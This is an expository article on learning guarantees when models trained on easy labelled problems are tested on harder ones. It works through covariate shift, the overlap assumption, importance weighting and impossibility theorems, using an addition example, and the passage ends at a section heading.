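# Guarantees for Hard Test Problems That Never Appear in Easy Training Data

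## Easy training problems, hard test problems and the overlap assumption

In supervised machine learning, an algorithm fits a model to problems with known answers, and people then use the model on problems with unknown answers. Statistical learning theory studies how far accuracy on the first set carries over to the second. Its classical results assume that both sets come from the same probability distribution. Later work on domain adaptation and covariate shift drops that assumption and usually replaces it with a weaker one called overlap, which requires that every kind of problem the model will be used on had some chance of appearing in training. Overlap fails by design when people train a model on easy problems and use it on hard ones.

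They do so because correct labels, the answers attached to training problems, are expensive or impossible to get for hard problems. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point to specialised physics problems that people who hold or are studying for a doctorate get wrong up to 40% of the time, although each problem has an objective answer. Such errors need not average out as random noise would, because a labeller who is right on easy problems and wrong on hard ones makes systematic mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models trained on labels from weaker ones, treats these mistakes as a pattern that the strong model can learn to copy. One way to avoid this is to keep only the trustworthy labels, which are those for easy problems. The experiments in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) do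 this with MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. They provide worked solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

Nobody can measure the model's error rate on the hard problems, because counting errors requires labels and the hard problems have none. The alternative is a guarantee, which is an argument from the labelled easy problems and some stated assumptions that the error rate on the hard problems stays below a given figure.

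### Distributions, risk and support

The labelled, easy problems come from the training distribution S, and the problems on which people will use the model come from the test distribution T. Much of the literature uses the terms "source" and "target" instead. In the usual set-up, which *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) also uses, the learner has labelled problems from S and unlabelled problems from T.

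A loss is a number that records how wrong an answer is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. A model's risk under a distribution is its expected loss there, so with 0-1 loss the risk is the error rate. R_S is the risk under the training distribution S, and R_T is the risk under the test distribution T. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training set, the risk measured on that set differs from the true risk by at most ε. If the training set is drawn from S, the true risk is R_S, so the guarantee does not by itself bound R_T.

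Nearly all the work on this problem assumes covariate shift, which means that the inputs follow different distributions in S and T, but the correct answer to a given input is the same in both (or, where answers are uncertain, has the same probabilities). This is hardly a restriction for problems with objective answers, such as sums. But covariate shift places no constraint on the answer to a problem that S never produces, because there is no training answer for the test answer to agree with.

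An addition example illustrates the remaining terms. A model learns to add two whole numbers that have the same number of digits. Each number has 1 to 5 digits in the training set and 1 to 10 in the test set, with every length equally likely within each set. Within a length, the digits follow the same distribution in both sets. Long sums are easy to label, but the example is useful because the right answers are beyond dispute and every probability can be worked out by hand.

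The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability or density. In the addition example, the support of S is all pairs of numbers with 1 to 5 digits. Support is a property of the distribution, not the sample, so an input can be in the support without appearing in the training set. A training set of a million sums contains almost none of the 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, but every pair is in the support because it could have been drawn. Pairs of six-digit numbers are outside the support because S gives them zero probability.

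The density ratio w(x) = T(x)/S(x) measures how much more likely an input is under T than under S. Each length from 1 to 5 has probability 1/5 in training and 1/10 in testing, so w = 0.5 for every sum with one of those lengths. For lengths 6 to 10, the denominator is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

### The importance-weighting identity

Correcting for covariate shift with this ratio goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The work was motivated by sample surveys and designed experiments, in which the observed units differ in distribution from the population of interest. Shimodaira weighted each observation's contribution to the log-likelihood and showed that, as the sample grows, the density ratio is the best weight if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces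 the truth. If the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best.

Importance weighting in its present form multiplies each training loss by w. Write L(x) for the expected loss of a fixed model on problem x. Covariate shift makes L the same function under S as under T, and the test risk then follows from the training distribution in one line:

E_S[w(x)·L(x)] = Σ_{x: S(x)>0} S(x)·(T(x)/S(x))·L(x) = Σ_{x: S(x)>0} T(x)·L(x) = Σ_{all x} T(x)·L(x) = R_T

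(For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.) Cancelling S(x) is valid because the sum includes only problems with S(x) > 0. The next step requires overlap because it extends the sum from the problems that S can produce to all problems. This is valid only if T gives no probability to the added problems or the model happens to have zero loss on them, and whether it does is what we want to find out.

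The derivation does not depend on the type of model or loss. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) uses the same argument to correct cross-validation, which estimates risk by training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The paper assumes that the density ratio is finite and known at the training inputs. The addition example meets this assumption, since the ratio is 0.5 at every training sum, but overlap still fails. The proof therefore also needs positive training density wherever test problems fall. A footnote in the paper limits its scope to "weak" extrapolation, into regions with only a few training samples, as distinct from extrapolation in the narrow sense, into regions with none.

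If L(x) = 1 for every problem, the identity implies that under overlap the weights average exactly 1 over the training distribution. In the addition example, where overlap fails, they average 0.5. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri state this result as part of a lemma in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010). They write P for the test distribution and Q for the training distribution, the reverse of several later papers.

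### Degrees of overlap

In measure-theoretic terms, overlap means that T is absolutely continuous with respect to S, so any set of problems with probability zero under S also has probability zero under T. The definition uses sets because a continuous distribution gives every point probability zero, so isolated gaps in the support don't violate overlap.

Many theorems make the stronger assumption that there is a constant B such that w(x) ≤ B for every x. If B = 1, the two distributions are the same, because weights that average 1 and never exceed 1 must equal 1 almost everywhere. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) describes the uniform bound as stringent and also treats a weaker condition, which limits only the average of w² over the training distribution. Redko and colleagues state the bounded-ratio condition using the inverse ratio, as a positive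 lower bound on S(b)/T(b) over a collection of sets b. If the collection is rich enough, that lower bound is 1/B.

Cortes and colleagues use Gaussian distributions to show that overlap does not guarantee that w is bounded or that the average of w² is finite. Suppose the training distribution S and the test distribution T have equal widths but different centres. Both have positive density at every real number, so overlap holds, but w grows without limit as x moves from the training centre towards the test centre and beyond. The average of w² is still finite in this case. It becomes infinite when the training distribution is less than about 0.71 times as wide as the test distribution, even though overlap still holds.

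Another version sets a lower bound on the training density. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, require S(x) ≥ ε, for some fixed ε > 0, wherever T(x) is positive, and call this sufficient support. This differs from requiring a bounded ratio. If S and T are the same bell curve, the ratio w equals 1 everywhere, but the density approaches zero in the tails, so no such ε exists.

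When overlap fails, the natural measure of the failure is the uncovered mass m, the probability that a problem drawn from T lies outside the support of S:

m = T({x : S(x) = 0})

Overlap holds when m = 0. When m is strictly between 0 and 1, overlap is partial, and training could contain only some of the kinds of problems in the test. In the addition example, five of the ten equally likely test lengths lie outside the training support, so m = 0.5. The average weight over the training distribution is always 1 − m, which is why it was 0.5 above. Real collections can have a similar m. The numbers of problems in the five levels of MATH are in a ratio of roughly 1:2:2:3:3, so if a model trained on levels 1 to 3 were tested on problems from the whole collection, about 55% of them would come from levels it had never seen.

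Overlap is thin when the support of S covers the support of T, but parts of T are so rare in S that the training set has few or no examples of them. Suppose that one training sum in a million had 6 to 10 digits, spread evenly over those lengths. The uncovered mass would drop from 0.5 to 0 and the identity would hold exactly. But each long sum would have a weight of 500,000, so estimates from finite samples would tend to be erratic. A training set of 10,000 sums would still have a 99% chance of containing no long sums, and one could not tell from such a set whether the overlap was thin or missing.

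*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) measures how thin the overlap is by averaging S(x)^(−γ) over the test distribution, for an exponent γ > 0. The average is larger when more test probability sits where training density is low, because S is small there. It is infinite for every γ if m > 0, but if m = 0 it may be finite up to some critical exponent. A small critical exponent means thin overlap and slow learning from training data alone. For example, if problem sizes follow exponential distributions and large sizes become rare twice as fast in training as in testing, the critical exponent is 1/2.

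### How two supports can relate

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) distinguish four possible relations between the training and test supports in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. They define support on pairs of input and label, but under covariate shift the inputs alone determine which case applies. They also count two supports as different only if the difference has positive probability. The table illustrates each relation with sums, again with every length equally likely within each set, except in the first row, where S and T would differ in how often the lengths occur.

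| Relation of the supports | Training lengths | Test lengths | Uncovered mass m | Weighting identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1–5 | 1–5 | 0 | holds |
| Training wider | 1–10 | 1–5 | 0 | holds |
| Test wider | 1–5 | 1–10 | 0.5 | fails |
| Partly overlapping | 1–5 | 4–8 | 0.6 | fails |

Training on easy problems produces the relations in the two lower rows. The test support is wider when people use the model on both easy and hard problems, as in the addition example. The supports only partly overlap when the easiest training problems also never come up in use. For example, a model may train on single-digit sums that no customer asks for. Fang and colleagues consider these two relations more common today than the others, because of biases in data collection, and also less studied.

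Their list leaves out the case where the supports don't overlap at all and m = 1. Experiments often create this case on purpose. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Hase and colleagues count problems with 2 or 3 reasoning steps as easy and those with 6 to 11 as hard, and leave out those with 4 or 5. When a model is trained on the easy problems and tested only on the hard ones, none of the test problems has a step count that appeared in training.

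### What "never appears in training" refers to

The sums missing from the training data are longer than those in it. In other tasks, test problems may exceed the training range in depth, such as the number of brackets nested inside one another, or in the number of steps in a solution. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) gives the example of planning problems with three steps in training and five in testing. Test problems may also exceed the training range on a difficulty score. Hase and colleagues use seven measures of hardness: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, the number of reasoning steps, and a score based on how well other models learn to predict the answer.

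These measures do not pick out the same problems. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models on each dataset. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the answerer's ability and the question's difficulty. The rank correlation between this difficulty and the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH. For answer length, the correlation was 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro, where longer answers tended to go with easier questions. Leaving many-step problems out of a MATH training set would therefore do little to remove the ones that are hard for language models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* similarly cautions that a chess puzzle's Elo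 rating, a score based on how human players fare, may not reflect how hard the puzzle is for a model.

Problems excluded from training can be harder to recognize when the cut-off is based on a difficulty score rather than length. A ten-digit sum is visibly longer than every training sum, but two word problems may read almost alike and still fall on opposite sides of a difficulty cut-off. Training on every difficulty level is also a weaker condition than overlap on the problems themselves, because a level can be present in training while many of its problems have no chance of appearing.

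Support therefore depends on how the problems are described. If we describe each sum by all its digits, m = 0.5. If we describe it only by the last digit of each number, every test sum has a counterpart in training, so m = 0, but those two digits aren't enough to work out the full answer. Johansson and colleagues note that the more dimensions a description has, the less likely overlap is to hold. Coarser features make overlap easier to obtain but may discard something the answer depends on.

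## What importance weighting returns when harder problems are rare or missing

In the addition example, the density ratio w(x) is undefined for sums of 6 to 10 digits, but a weighted estimate never uses it there. The estimate averages w(x)·L(x) over the training sums, where w is always 0.5, so the formula still returns an ordinary-looking number. Johansson and colleagues call importance weighting inapplicable without modification when the training distribution lacks sufficient support.

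### The limit without overlap

Let x₁, …, xₙ be independent draws from S. The plain weighted estimate is (1/n)·Σ w(xᵢ)·L(xᵢ), and as n grows it converges to its expectation under S. The weights come from importance sampling, a simulation technique that draws from one distribution in order to estimate an average under another. In lecture slides on the technique, Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, writes this expectation as an integral over only those points that the sampling distribution can produce. For training and test problems, this means:

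limit = Σ_{x: S(x)>0} T(x)·L(x) = R_T − Σ_{x: S(x)=0} T(x)·L(x)

The estimate therefore converges to the part of the test risk that comes from problems the training data can include. It omits the rest, which under 0-1 loss can be anything from 0 to m.

Suppose the training sums have lengths 1 to 5, half the test sums are longer, and a model gets 2% of sums wrong at each training length. The plain importance-weighted estimate of its test error converges to 0.5 × 2% = 1%. The true test error is 2% if the model also gets 2% of the longer sums wrong, and 51% if it gets all of them wrong, but the estimate is 1% in both cases. More training data narrows the confidence interval around 1%, which makes the estimate look more reliable without correcting it.

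A common variant, the self-normalised estimate, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which helps when the densities are known only up to a constant. Without overlap, it converges to the average loss on the covered test problems, which is 2% in the example. This would be correct if the model did equally well on long and short sums, but whether it does is unknown. Owen points out that the self-normalised estimate also has a stricter support condition. It needs S to be positive wherever T is positive, while the plain estimate needs this only where the loss is also nonzero. If the model made no mistakes on long sums, the plain estimate of 1% would be correct and the self-normalised estimate of 2% would be too high.

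The direction of the plain estimate's error depends on what one weights. Weighting the model's accuracy instead of its error gives 0.5 × 98% = 49%, so the estimated accuracy and the estimated error add up to only 50%. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case with two features. The second feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 in testing, so the supports don't overlap and every training example has weight zero. The plain estimate is then zero whatever the model does, implying perfect performance if the measure is error and total failure if it is accuracy. The self-normalised estimate is 0/0, which is undefined.

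Importance weighting has the same limitation in training as in evaluation. Weighted training picks the model with the lowest weighted loss on the training set. Every training sum in the example has the same weight, so weighted training picks the same model as unweighted training. Two models that agree on short sums get the same score, however much they differ on long ones.

A doubly robust correction uses unlabelled test problems as well as weighted training problems. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* analyses a version that first fits a pilot model to the labelled problems. It then scores a candidate model by its squared distance from the pilot's answers on the unlabelled test problems, and uses the weighted training problems to correct for the pilot's mistakes. This correction covers only problems that S can produce. Without overlap, and with correct weights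 elsewhere, the score converges to the candidate's squared error on covered problems plus its squared disagreement with the pilot on uncovered ones. A candidate can therefore score well on long sums by repeating the pilot's errors. The paper's theorem rules this out by assuming that the density ratio is finite everywhere. Its leading error term is the product of the ratio estimate's error and the pilot's error, both averaged over the training distribution.

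### The average weight as a check

The weights average 1 − m over the training distribution, so anyone who knows the true ratios can check for missing support by averaging them over the training set. In the addition example the average is 0.5, which means half the test distribution is missing. The check is practical for synthetic problems, because whoever wrote the generators knows both distributions. For word problems or code, nobody has a formula for S or T, so the ratios have to be estimated from samples of unlabelled inputs.

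Estimated ratios can hide the gap because many methods force them to average 1. The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), for example, fits weights that turn S into a close approximation of T and requires the result to be a probability distribution. Chen and colleagues build on this procedure, so their weights sum to the number of training examples. In their experiments, they also self-normalise the weights of every method they compare. In the addition example, such rescaling turns each weight of 0.5 into 1 and the estimate of 1% into 2%, which removes the only sign of the missing half.

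Another popular method trains a classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs and weights each training input by the classifier's odds that it is a test input. With equal numbers of training and test inputs, an ideal classifier would give any short sum a 1/3 probability of being a test sum, or odds of 0.5, and would be certain that every long sum is a test sum. That certainty is evidence that training lacks long sums, but it doesn't affect the estimate, which uses the classifier's output only at training inputs. A less flexible classifier may not reach that certainty. For example, a logistic regression on length would give finite odds at every length, including those absent from training.

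### Thin overlap and the second moment of the weights

Now suppose that long sums, of lengths 6 to 10, have a total training probability of 0.001, spread evenly, and lengths 1 to 5 share the remaining 0.999. Overlap holds and the plain estimate is unbiased. A long sum has a weight of 0.1/0.0002 = 500, and a short one still has a weight of about 0.5. Among 10,000 training sums, about 10 will be long, and those 10 represent half the test distribution.

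Suppose the model gets 2% of short sums and 60% of long sums wrong, so its true test error is 31%. Each long sum it gets wrong adds 500/10,000, or 5 percentage points, to the estimate. If a training set happens to contain two more such errors than expected, the estimate rises from 31% to 41%. The standard deviation of the plain estimate is about 12 points. Self-normalising reduces it to about 9, by Owen's approximate formula.

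The quantity behind this instability is the second moment of the weights, their average square over the training distribution. It also equals the average weight over the test distribution:

E_S[w²] = Σ S(x)·(T(x)/S(x))² = Σ T(x)·w(x) = E_T[w]

In the example, half the test sums have weight 0.5 and half have weight 500, so the second moment is about 250. Two standard measures of the distance between distributions can be calculated directly from the second moment. The chi-squared divergence, which averages (w − 1)² over S, is the second moment minus 1. Under overlap, this is also the variance of the weights. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the base-2 logarithm of the second moment, here about 8.

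Cortes and colleagues turn the second moment into a guarantee. Let R̂ be the plain weighted estimate for one model, fixed in advance, and let B be the largest weight. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ R̂ + 2B·ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2·E_S[w²]·ln(1/δ)/n)

With 10,000 sums and δ = 0.05, the two added terms are 0.10 and 0.39, so the bound guarantees that the test error exceeds the estimate by at most 49 percentage points. If S and T were the same distribution, the margin would be 2.5 points. Reducing the margin from 49 to 5 points in the thin case takes about 640,000 training sums. A cruder bound in the same paper uses only the largest weight. Its margin at 10,000 sums is several hundred percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

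A matching lower bound shows that a larger second moment makes the estimate itself less accurate. If the set of candidate models includes one that gets everything wrong, under mild conditions there is some fixed positive probability that the estimate for at least one model is off by √((E_S[w²] − 1)/(4n)) or more. In the example, this error is 8 points.

Cortes and colleagues also cover weights with no upper limit, provided their second moment is finite. The margin then shrinks as n^(−3/8) rather than n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as many examples instead of 4. A follow-up, *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013), proves bounds that need only some moment of order above 1 to be finite, even if the second is not.

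An experiment in the 2010 paper compares a case that meets the finite-second-moment condition with one that doesn't. The training and test distributions are each an even mixture of two bell curves in the plane, with one centre in common. The task is to separate points inside a circle from those outside, using lines that touch the circle. When the training curves were 0.75 times as wide as the test curves, which keeps the second moment finite, weighted training succeeded fairly quickly. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points and varied widely over 40 runs. Both cases have full overlap, but in the second a few extreme points carry most of the weight and largely determine which line the algorithm chooses.

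### Effective sample size

Practitioners often summarise uneven weights by an effective sample size:

n_e = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Owen derives the effective sample size from the variance of a weighted average. If n independent observations have the same variance and their weights are fixed, their weighted average has the same variance as an unweighted average of n_e observations. In the worked case, 10,000 training sums, 10 of them long, have an effective sample size of about 40. Owen treats the weights as unrelated to the losses in this derivation, but notes that in importance sampling both depend on the same x. Elvira (2018) traces the underlying idea to a ratio between the variances of a plain simulation estimate and a weighted one. The formula above only approximates that ratio.

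As an example, Owen estimated the chance that a ten-task software project, which takes about 18 days on average, runs past 70 days. He first made long delays more common by simulating each task as taking four times as long on average, then reweighted the results. The 10,000 simulations had an effective sample size of 4.9, and a single one carried 43% of the weight. When he lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and ran 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size rose to 7,470. Someone who has labels only for easy problems cannot change the sampling distribution in this way, as Owen could with a simulator.

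A high effective size does not show that the training set covers T, although a low one is a useful warning. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (Martino, Elvira and Louzada, 2016) relates the formula to the Euclidean distance between the normalised weights and equal weights. The formula therefore measures how uneven the weights are, and equal weights give the highest possible effective size even when the weighted examples cover only half of T. The table shows what happens in the worked case when a training set of 10,000 sums contains fewer than the expected 10 long sums.

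| Long sums in the training set | Average weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 49 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 120 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 10,000 |

The effective sample size rises as long sums disappear from the training data, even though there is less evidence about them. The average weight falls, as it should, but it is also noisy when the training and test data overlap little. Its standard deviation in this example is 0.16, so an average of 0.70 could easily arise by chance when nothing is missing.

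### Capping and flattening the weights

The usual remedy for a few huge weights is to shrink them, for example by capping them at some value. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Kimura and Hino, 2023) describes two smoother options: raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, or dividing T by a mixture of S and T instead of by S alone. All three methods reduce variance but add bias.

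Capping large weights can badly bias the estimate when those weights are correct. If we cap the weights at 50 in the worked case, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 12 points to about 1, but the estimate now centres on 4%, when the true test error is 31%. In the circle experiment, Cortes and colleagues saw no change from capping until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then performance got worse. Averaging the weights within quantiles worked better there and sped up learning. They expect capping to help less when large weights reflect the true ratio than when they result from errors in estimating it.

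None of these adjustments can help when test problems fall outside the training support, because they only change the multipliers on training losses. Kimura and Hino exclude this case by defining covariate shift to require that the training support contain the test support.

### Zero probability and very small probability

A finite sample without long sums cannot show whether overlap is missing or just thin, but it does limit how common long sums can be. If n draws from S contain none, the 95% upper limit on p, the probability of drawing one, is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n. After 10,000 such draws, any p from 0 to 0.0003 is plausible. Even at 0.0003, long sums would have a weight of about 1,700, and a typical training set of 10,000 would have an effective size of about 12. A training set without long sums gives the same estimate whether their probability is zero or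 tiny, so the distinction matters little in practice.

When a language model writes the training problems, harder problems can have positive probability and still be too rare to be likely to appear. The model computes the probability of each token, or piece of text, with a softmax function, whose outputs are never exactly zero, so every string has some positive probability. S therefore formally covers every possible test problem, and m = 0. But if a model asked for sums of up to five digits writes a longer one once in a billion times, long sums have a weight of 500 million, and one would need about 3 billion training sums for a 95% chance of seeing at least one long sum. Common sampling settings also cut off the least likely tokens, which makes the probability of many strings exactly zero.

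A hard problem that turns up by chance also needs a correct label. If people discard the problems they cannot label reliably, those problems have zero probability in the distribution of labelled examples, however often the generator produces them.

### Overlap in many dimensions

Problems written in ordinary language have many features, which makes bounded weights hard to obtain. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studied this question for causal inference, where researchers compare treated with untreated people. The mathematics also applies if test problems replace one group and training problems replace the other. If we pool equal numbers of both, strict overlap means that, given all of a problem's features, the probability that it came from the test set lies between η and 1 − η. For η = 0.1, this keeps every weight between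 1/9 and 9.

This condition applies to each problem separately, but it also limits how far the two distributions can differ as a whole. With η = 0.1, the chi-squared divergence cannot exceed 7.1. (Importance weighting requires only the upper limit on the weights, which by itself caps the divergence at 8.) D'Amour and colleagues use the bound on divergence to limit how much feature averages can differ. If p features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between a feature's averages in S and T is at most √(7.1/p) when averaged over all features. That is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000.

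Many small differences between training and test problems can together violate strict overlap. Under strict overlap, no classifier can distinguish the two with accuracy above 1 − η. But if thousands of independent features each differ slightly between the two sets, a classifier that combines them is nearly perfect, so strict overlap must fail. More data doesn't help, because overlap is a property of the distributions and doesn't depend on sample size.

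In such cases, the weights can be useless even though the training and test distributions overlap in the ordinary sense. Suppose 1,000 independent, normally distributed features each differ in mean between training and test by a tenth of a standard deviation. The density ratio is finite everywhere, but the second moment of the weights is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Dividing 10,000 examples by that number gives an effective sample size below one.

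The result has exceptions. The averages can differ more if the features are highly correlated, so that most of their variance lies in a few directions. Strict overlap is also easier to satisfy if the difference between S and T depends only on a few features or on a low-dimensional summary of them. Neither exception helps with the addition sums, because S and T differ only in length, and length lacks overlap.

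Researchers often respond to poor overlap by trimming, or dropping the cases with extreme ratios. D'Amour and colleagues show that this can discard nearly everything. If the best classifier can tell training problems from test problems with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of the pooled problems can have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 of coming from the test set. Trimming also changes the quantity being estimated. For a model trained on easy problems, it would remove the hard test problems first.

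### Weighting on chosen features

Mandoline, the method of Chen and colleagues, handles high-dimensional data by computing weights from only a few properties. The user chooses properties that matter to the task and differ between the two sets, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, and writes a yes-or-no "slicing function" for each.

In a synthetic experiment, Chen and colleagues showed why ignoring irrelevant features can help. They generated data with one relevant property and added an irrelevant feature that was always 1 in the test data but 1 only with a small probability p in the training data. If nothing else differed, training examples with the feature would have a weight of 1/p and all others a weight of zero, so n training examples would have an effective sample size of about n·p. As p approached zero, the error of classifier-based weighting on all features grew until it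 exceeded the original gap between training and test performance, so making no correction would have been better. Mandoline ignored the extra feature and had a relative error of 0.01.

Standard weighting also did worse than no correction in an experiment with real text. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the test collection, MNLI, covered more genres than the training collection, SNLI. On a two-way version of the task, uncorrected accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points across eight models. Three standard weighting methods were off by 3.3 to 3.7 points, and Mandoline by 1.6.

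The method works only if the omitted features are irrelevant and the chosen ones overlap between the two sets, and its theory assumes the overlap. Its error bound includes a term for relevant properties that differ between the sets but that the user left out. If someone sliced the addition sums by a property unrelated to length, that term alone would be 1, and the bound would allow any error rate. In Chen and colleagues' hardest test, the original data had almost no overlap. The test collection, HANS, consists of sentence pairs that share their words, and half of them have the answer "does not follow". In SNLI, the training collection, only 1.7% of such pairs have that answer. Chen and colleagues therefore moved 1% of HANS into the training collection before estimating performance on the rest.

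### Estimating ratios that have no upper limit

Recent theory has relaxed the assumption that weights are bounded or known. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimate an unbounded ratio from unlabelled samples of both distributions. They first estimate the relative ratio, which divides T by the mixture (1 − α)·S + α·T and so never exceeds 1/α. They then cap this estimate slightly below 1/α and convert it into an ordinary density ratio. The cap rises with the sample size, so larger samples allow larger weights. They prove that the estimated ratio converges to the true one, and that a regression weighted by it can learn at a nearly optimal rate.

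The result still assumes that the ratio exists, which requires overlap, and that some moment of the weights above the second is finite. In one of the paper's examples, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the test density is −log(x). The ratio grows without limit near zero, but every interval with positive test probability also has positive training probability. The relative ratio must also be smooth. At the lowest smoothness the theorem allows, reaching the nearly optimal rate over the full range of regression problems requires the number of unlabelled inputs to grow as the square of the number of labelled ones. Ignoring constants, 10,000 labelled problems would require 100 million unlabelled ones from each distribution.

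The procedure would also run on the original addition example, although the theorem does not cover it. With α = 1/2, the relative ratio is 2/3 for short sums and 2 for long ones, so it is finite everywhere. Converting it back gives the correct weight of 0.5 for short sums and the largest weight the cut-off permits for long ones. No training sum is long, so none receives that largest weight, and the model that gets 2% of short sums wrong again has a weighted error of 1%.

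## Why unlabelled hard problems cannot replace overlap

Unlabelled hard problems are often easy to collect in large numbers, but without a further assumption, no algorithm can use them to guarantee better than guessing on problems the labelled data doesn't cover. This holds whatever the learner's size or computing time. The failure of importance weighting without overlap doesn't establish this limit, because importance weighting uses unlabelled hard problems only to estimate density ratios, and another algorithm might learn more from them.

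### Two labelling rules that produce the same data

The argument is simplest with two labels, so we turn the addition example into a yes-or-no task. Each problem shows a sum with a proposed answer, and the model classifies the answer as correct or incorrect. The learner receives labelled problems with numbers of 1 to 5 digits and unlabelled problems with numbers of 1 to 10 digits.

Now consider two labelling rules. Rule g is ordinary arithmetic. Rule g′ agrees with g up to five digits and gives the opposite verdict on every longer sum. Covariate shift holds under both rules, because each matches the training labels on every problem that S can produce. The labelled data are the same under g and g′, since S never produces a long sum, and the unlabelled data are the same because they carry no verdicts. The learner therefore returns the same model whichever rule is true. (If it makes random choices,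 it returns the same models with the same probabilities.)

On any long sum the model answers yes or no, and that answer is correct under exactly one of the two rules. Its error rates on long sums under g and g′ therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. For the whole test distribution, let c be the probability of drawing a covered problem that the model gets wrong. Then

(R_T under g) + (R_T under g′) = 2c + m

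and the larger of the two risks is at least c + m/2. If the model gets 2% of short sums wrong and m = 0.5, one of the two rules gives it a test error of at least 26%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, states the argument for learners that see only training problems. Adding a billion unlabelled long sums would not help a learner choose between g and g′, because the sums look the same under both rules. A single labelled long sum, or any assumption that excludes one of the rules, would be enough to distinguish them.

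### The theorems of 2010

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) turned this argument into two theorems about yes-or-no tasks. The theorems measure success relative to a class H of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and use two quantities that depend on H.

The first is a distance between the input distributions:

d = 2·sup |S(A) − T(A)|

Here A ranges over the sets of inputs on which some two classifiers in H disagree. The distance runs from 0 to 2, and it ignores any difference between S and T that the classifiers in H cannot pick up. One can estimate it from unlabelled problems. The second quantity is the error of the best joint classifier:

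λ = inf over h in H of [R_S(h) + R_T(h)]

λ is small if a single classifier in H does well on both distributions. Earlier work had shown that low training error carries over to the test when d and λ are both small. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

Theorem 1 assumes covariate shift and a small λ. Suppose that, within some subset of the inputs, the sets that the classifiers in H label 1 are nested inside one another, and that there are more than two such sets. Then for every ε > 0 there are a labelled training distribution S and an unlabelled test distribution T with the following property. For every learner and all sizes of the labelled and unlabelled samples, there is a labelling function for which

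1. λ ≤ ε,
2. covariate shift holds, and
3. with probability at least 1/2 over the two samples, the learner's test error is at least 1/2.

Theorem 2 reaches the same conclusion by assuming covariate shift and d ≤ ε in place of λ ≤ ε. It requires the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way, to be much smaller than the number of inputs. If there are infinitely many inputs, any class with a finite VC dimension qualifies.

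In both theorems, S and T are fixed first, and the labelling function is chosen after the learner and the sample sizes. The theorems therefore show that each learner fails on some labelling that its data could not have excluded, but that labelling may differ from one learner to another.

### Odd and even points

The proof of Theorem 2 places inputs on a line at the multiples of a small step ξ, from 0 to 1. The training distribution is uniform over the odd multiples, all labelled 0, and the test distribution is uniform over the even multiples. The class H consists of thresholds, which assign label 1 to everything below some point and 0 to everything else. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains nearly equal numbers of odd and even points, so d is small. The supports are still disjoint, so covariate shift holds however the even points are labelled. The proof uses two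 labelling rules, one that labels all the even points 1 and one that labels them all 0, and the argument from the yes-or-no sums applies with m = 1.

The paper gives loose constants, d = ξ and λ = 1 − ξ, for the version in which the even points are labelled 1. With n points in each set, an interval can hold at most one more point from one set than from the other, a difference in probability of 1/n. The definition doubles this, so d = 2/n, or about 4ξ. The best joint threshold lies just above zero and misclassifies only the even points beyond it, so λ = 1 − 1/n, or about 1 − 2ξ. In the paper's illustration, where ξ = 2/23 and each set has six points, d is 0.33 rather than 0.09 and λ is 0.83 rather than 0.91. The conclusion still holds, because d approaches 0 and λ approaches 1 as the points get closer together.

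The uncovered problems in this construction lie in the gaps between the training problems, so they are no more extreme. Assuming that neighbouring inputs usually share a label would exclude one of the two rules, but covariate shift does not include that assumption.

### Reweighting that succeeds or fails on identical data

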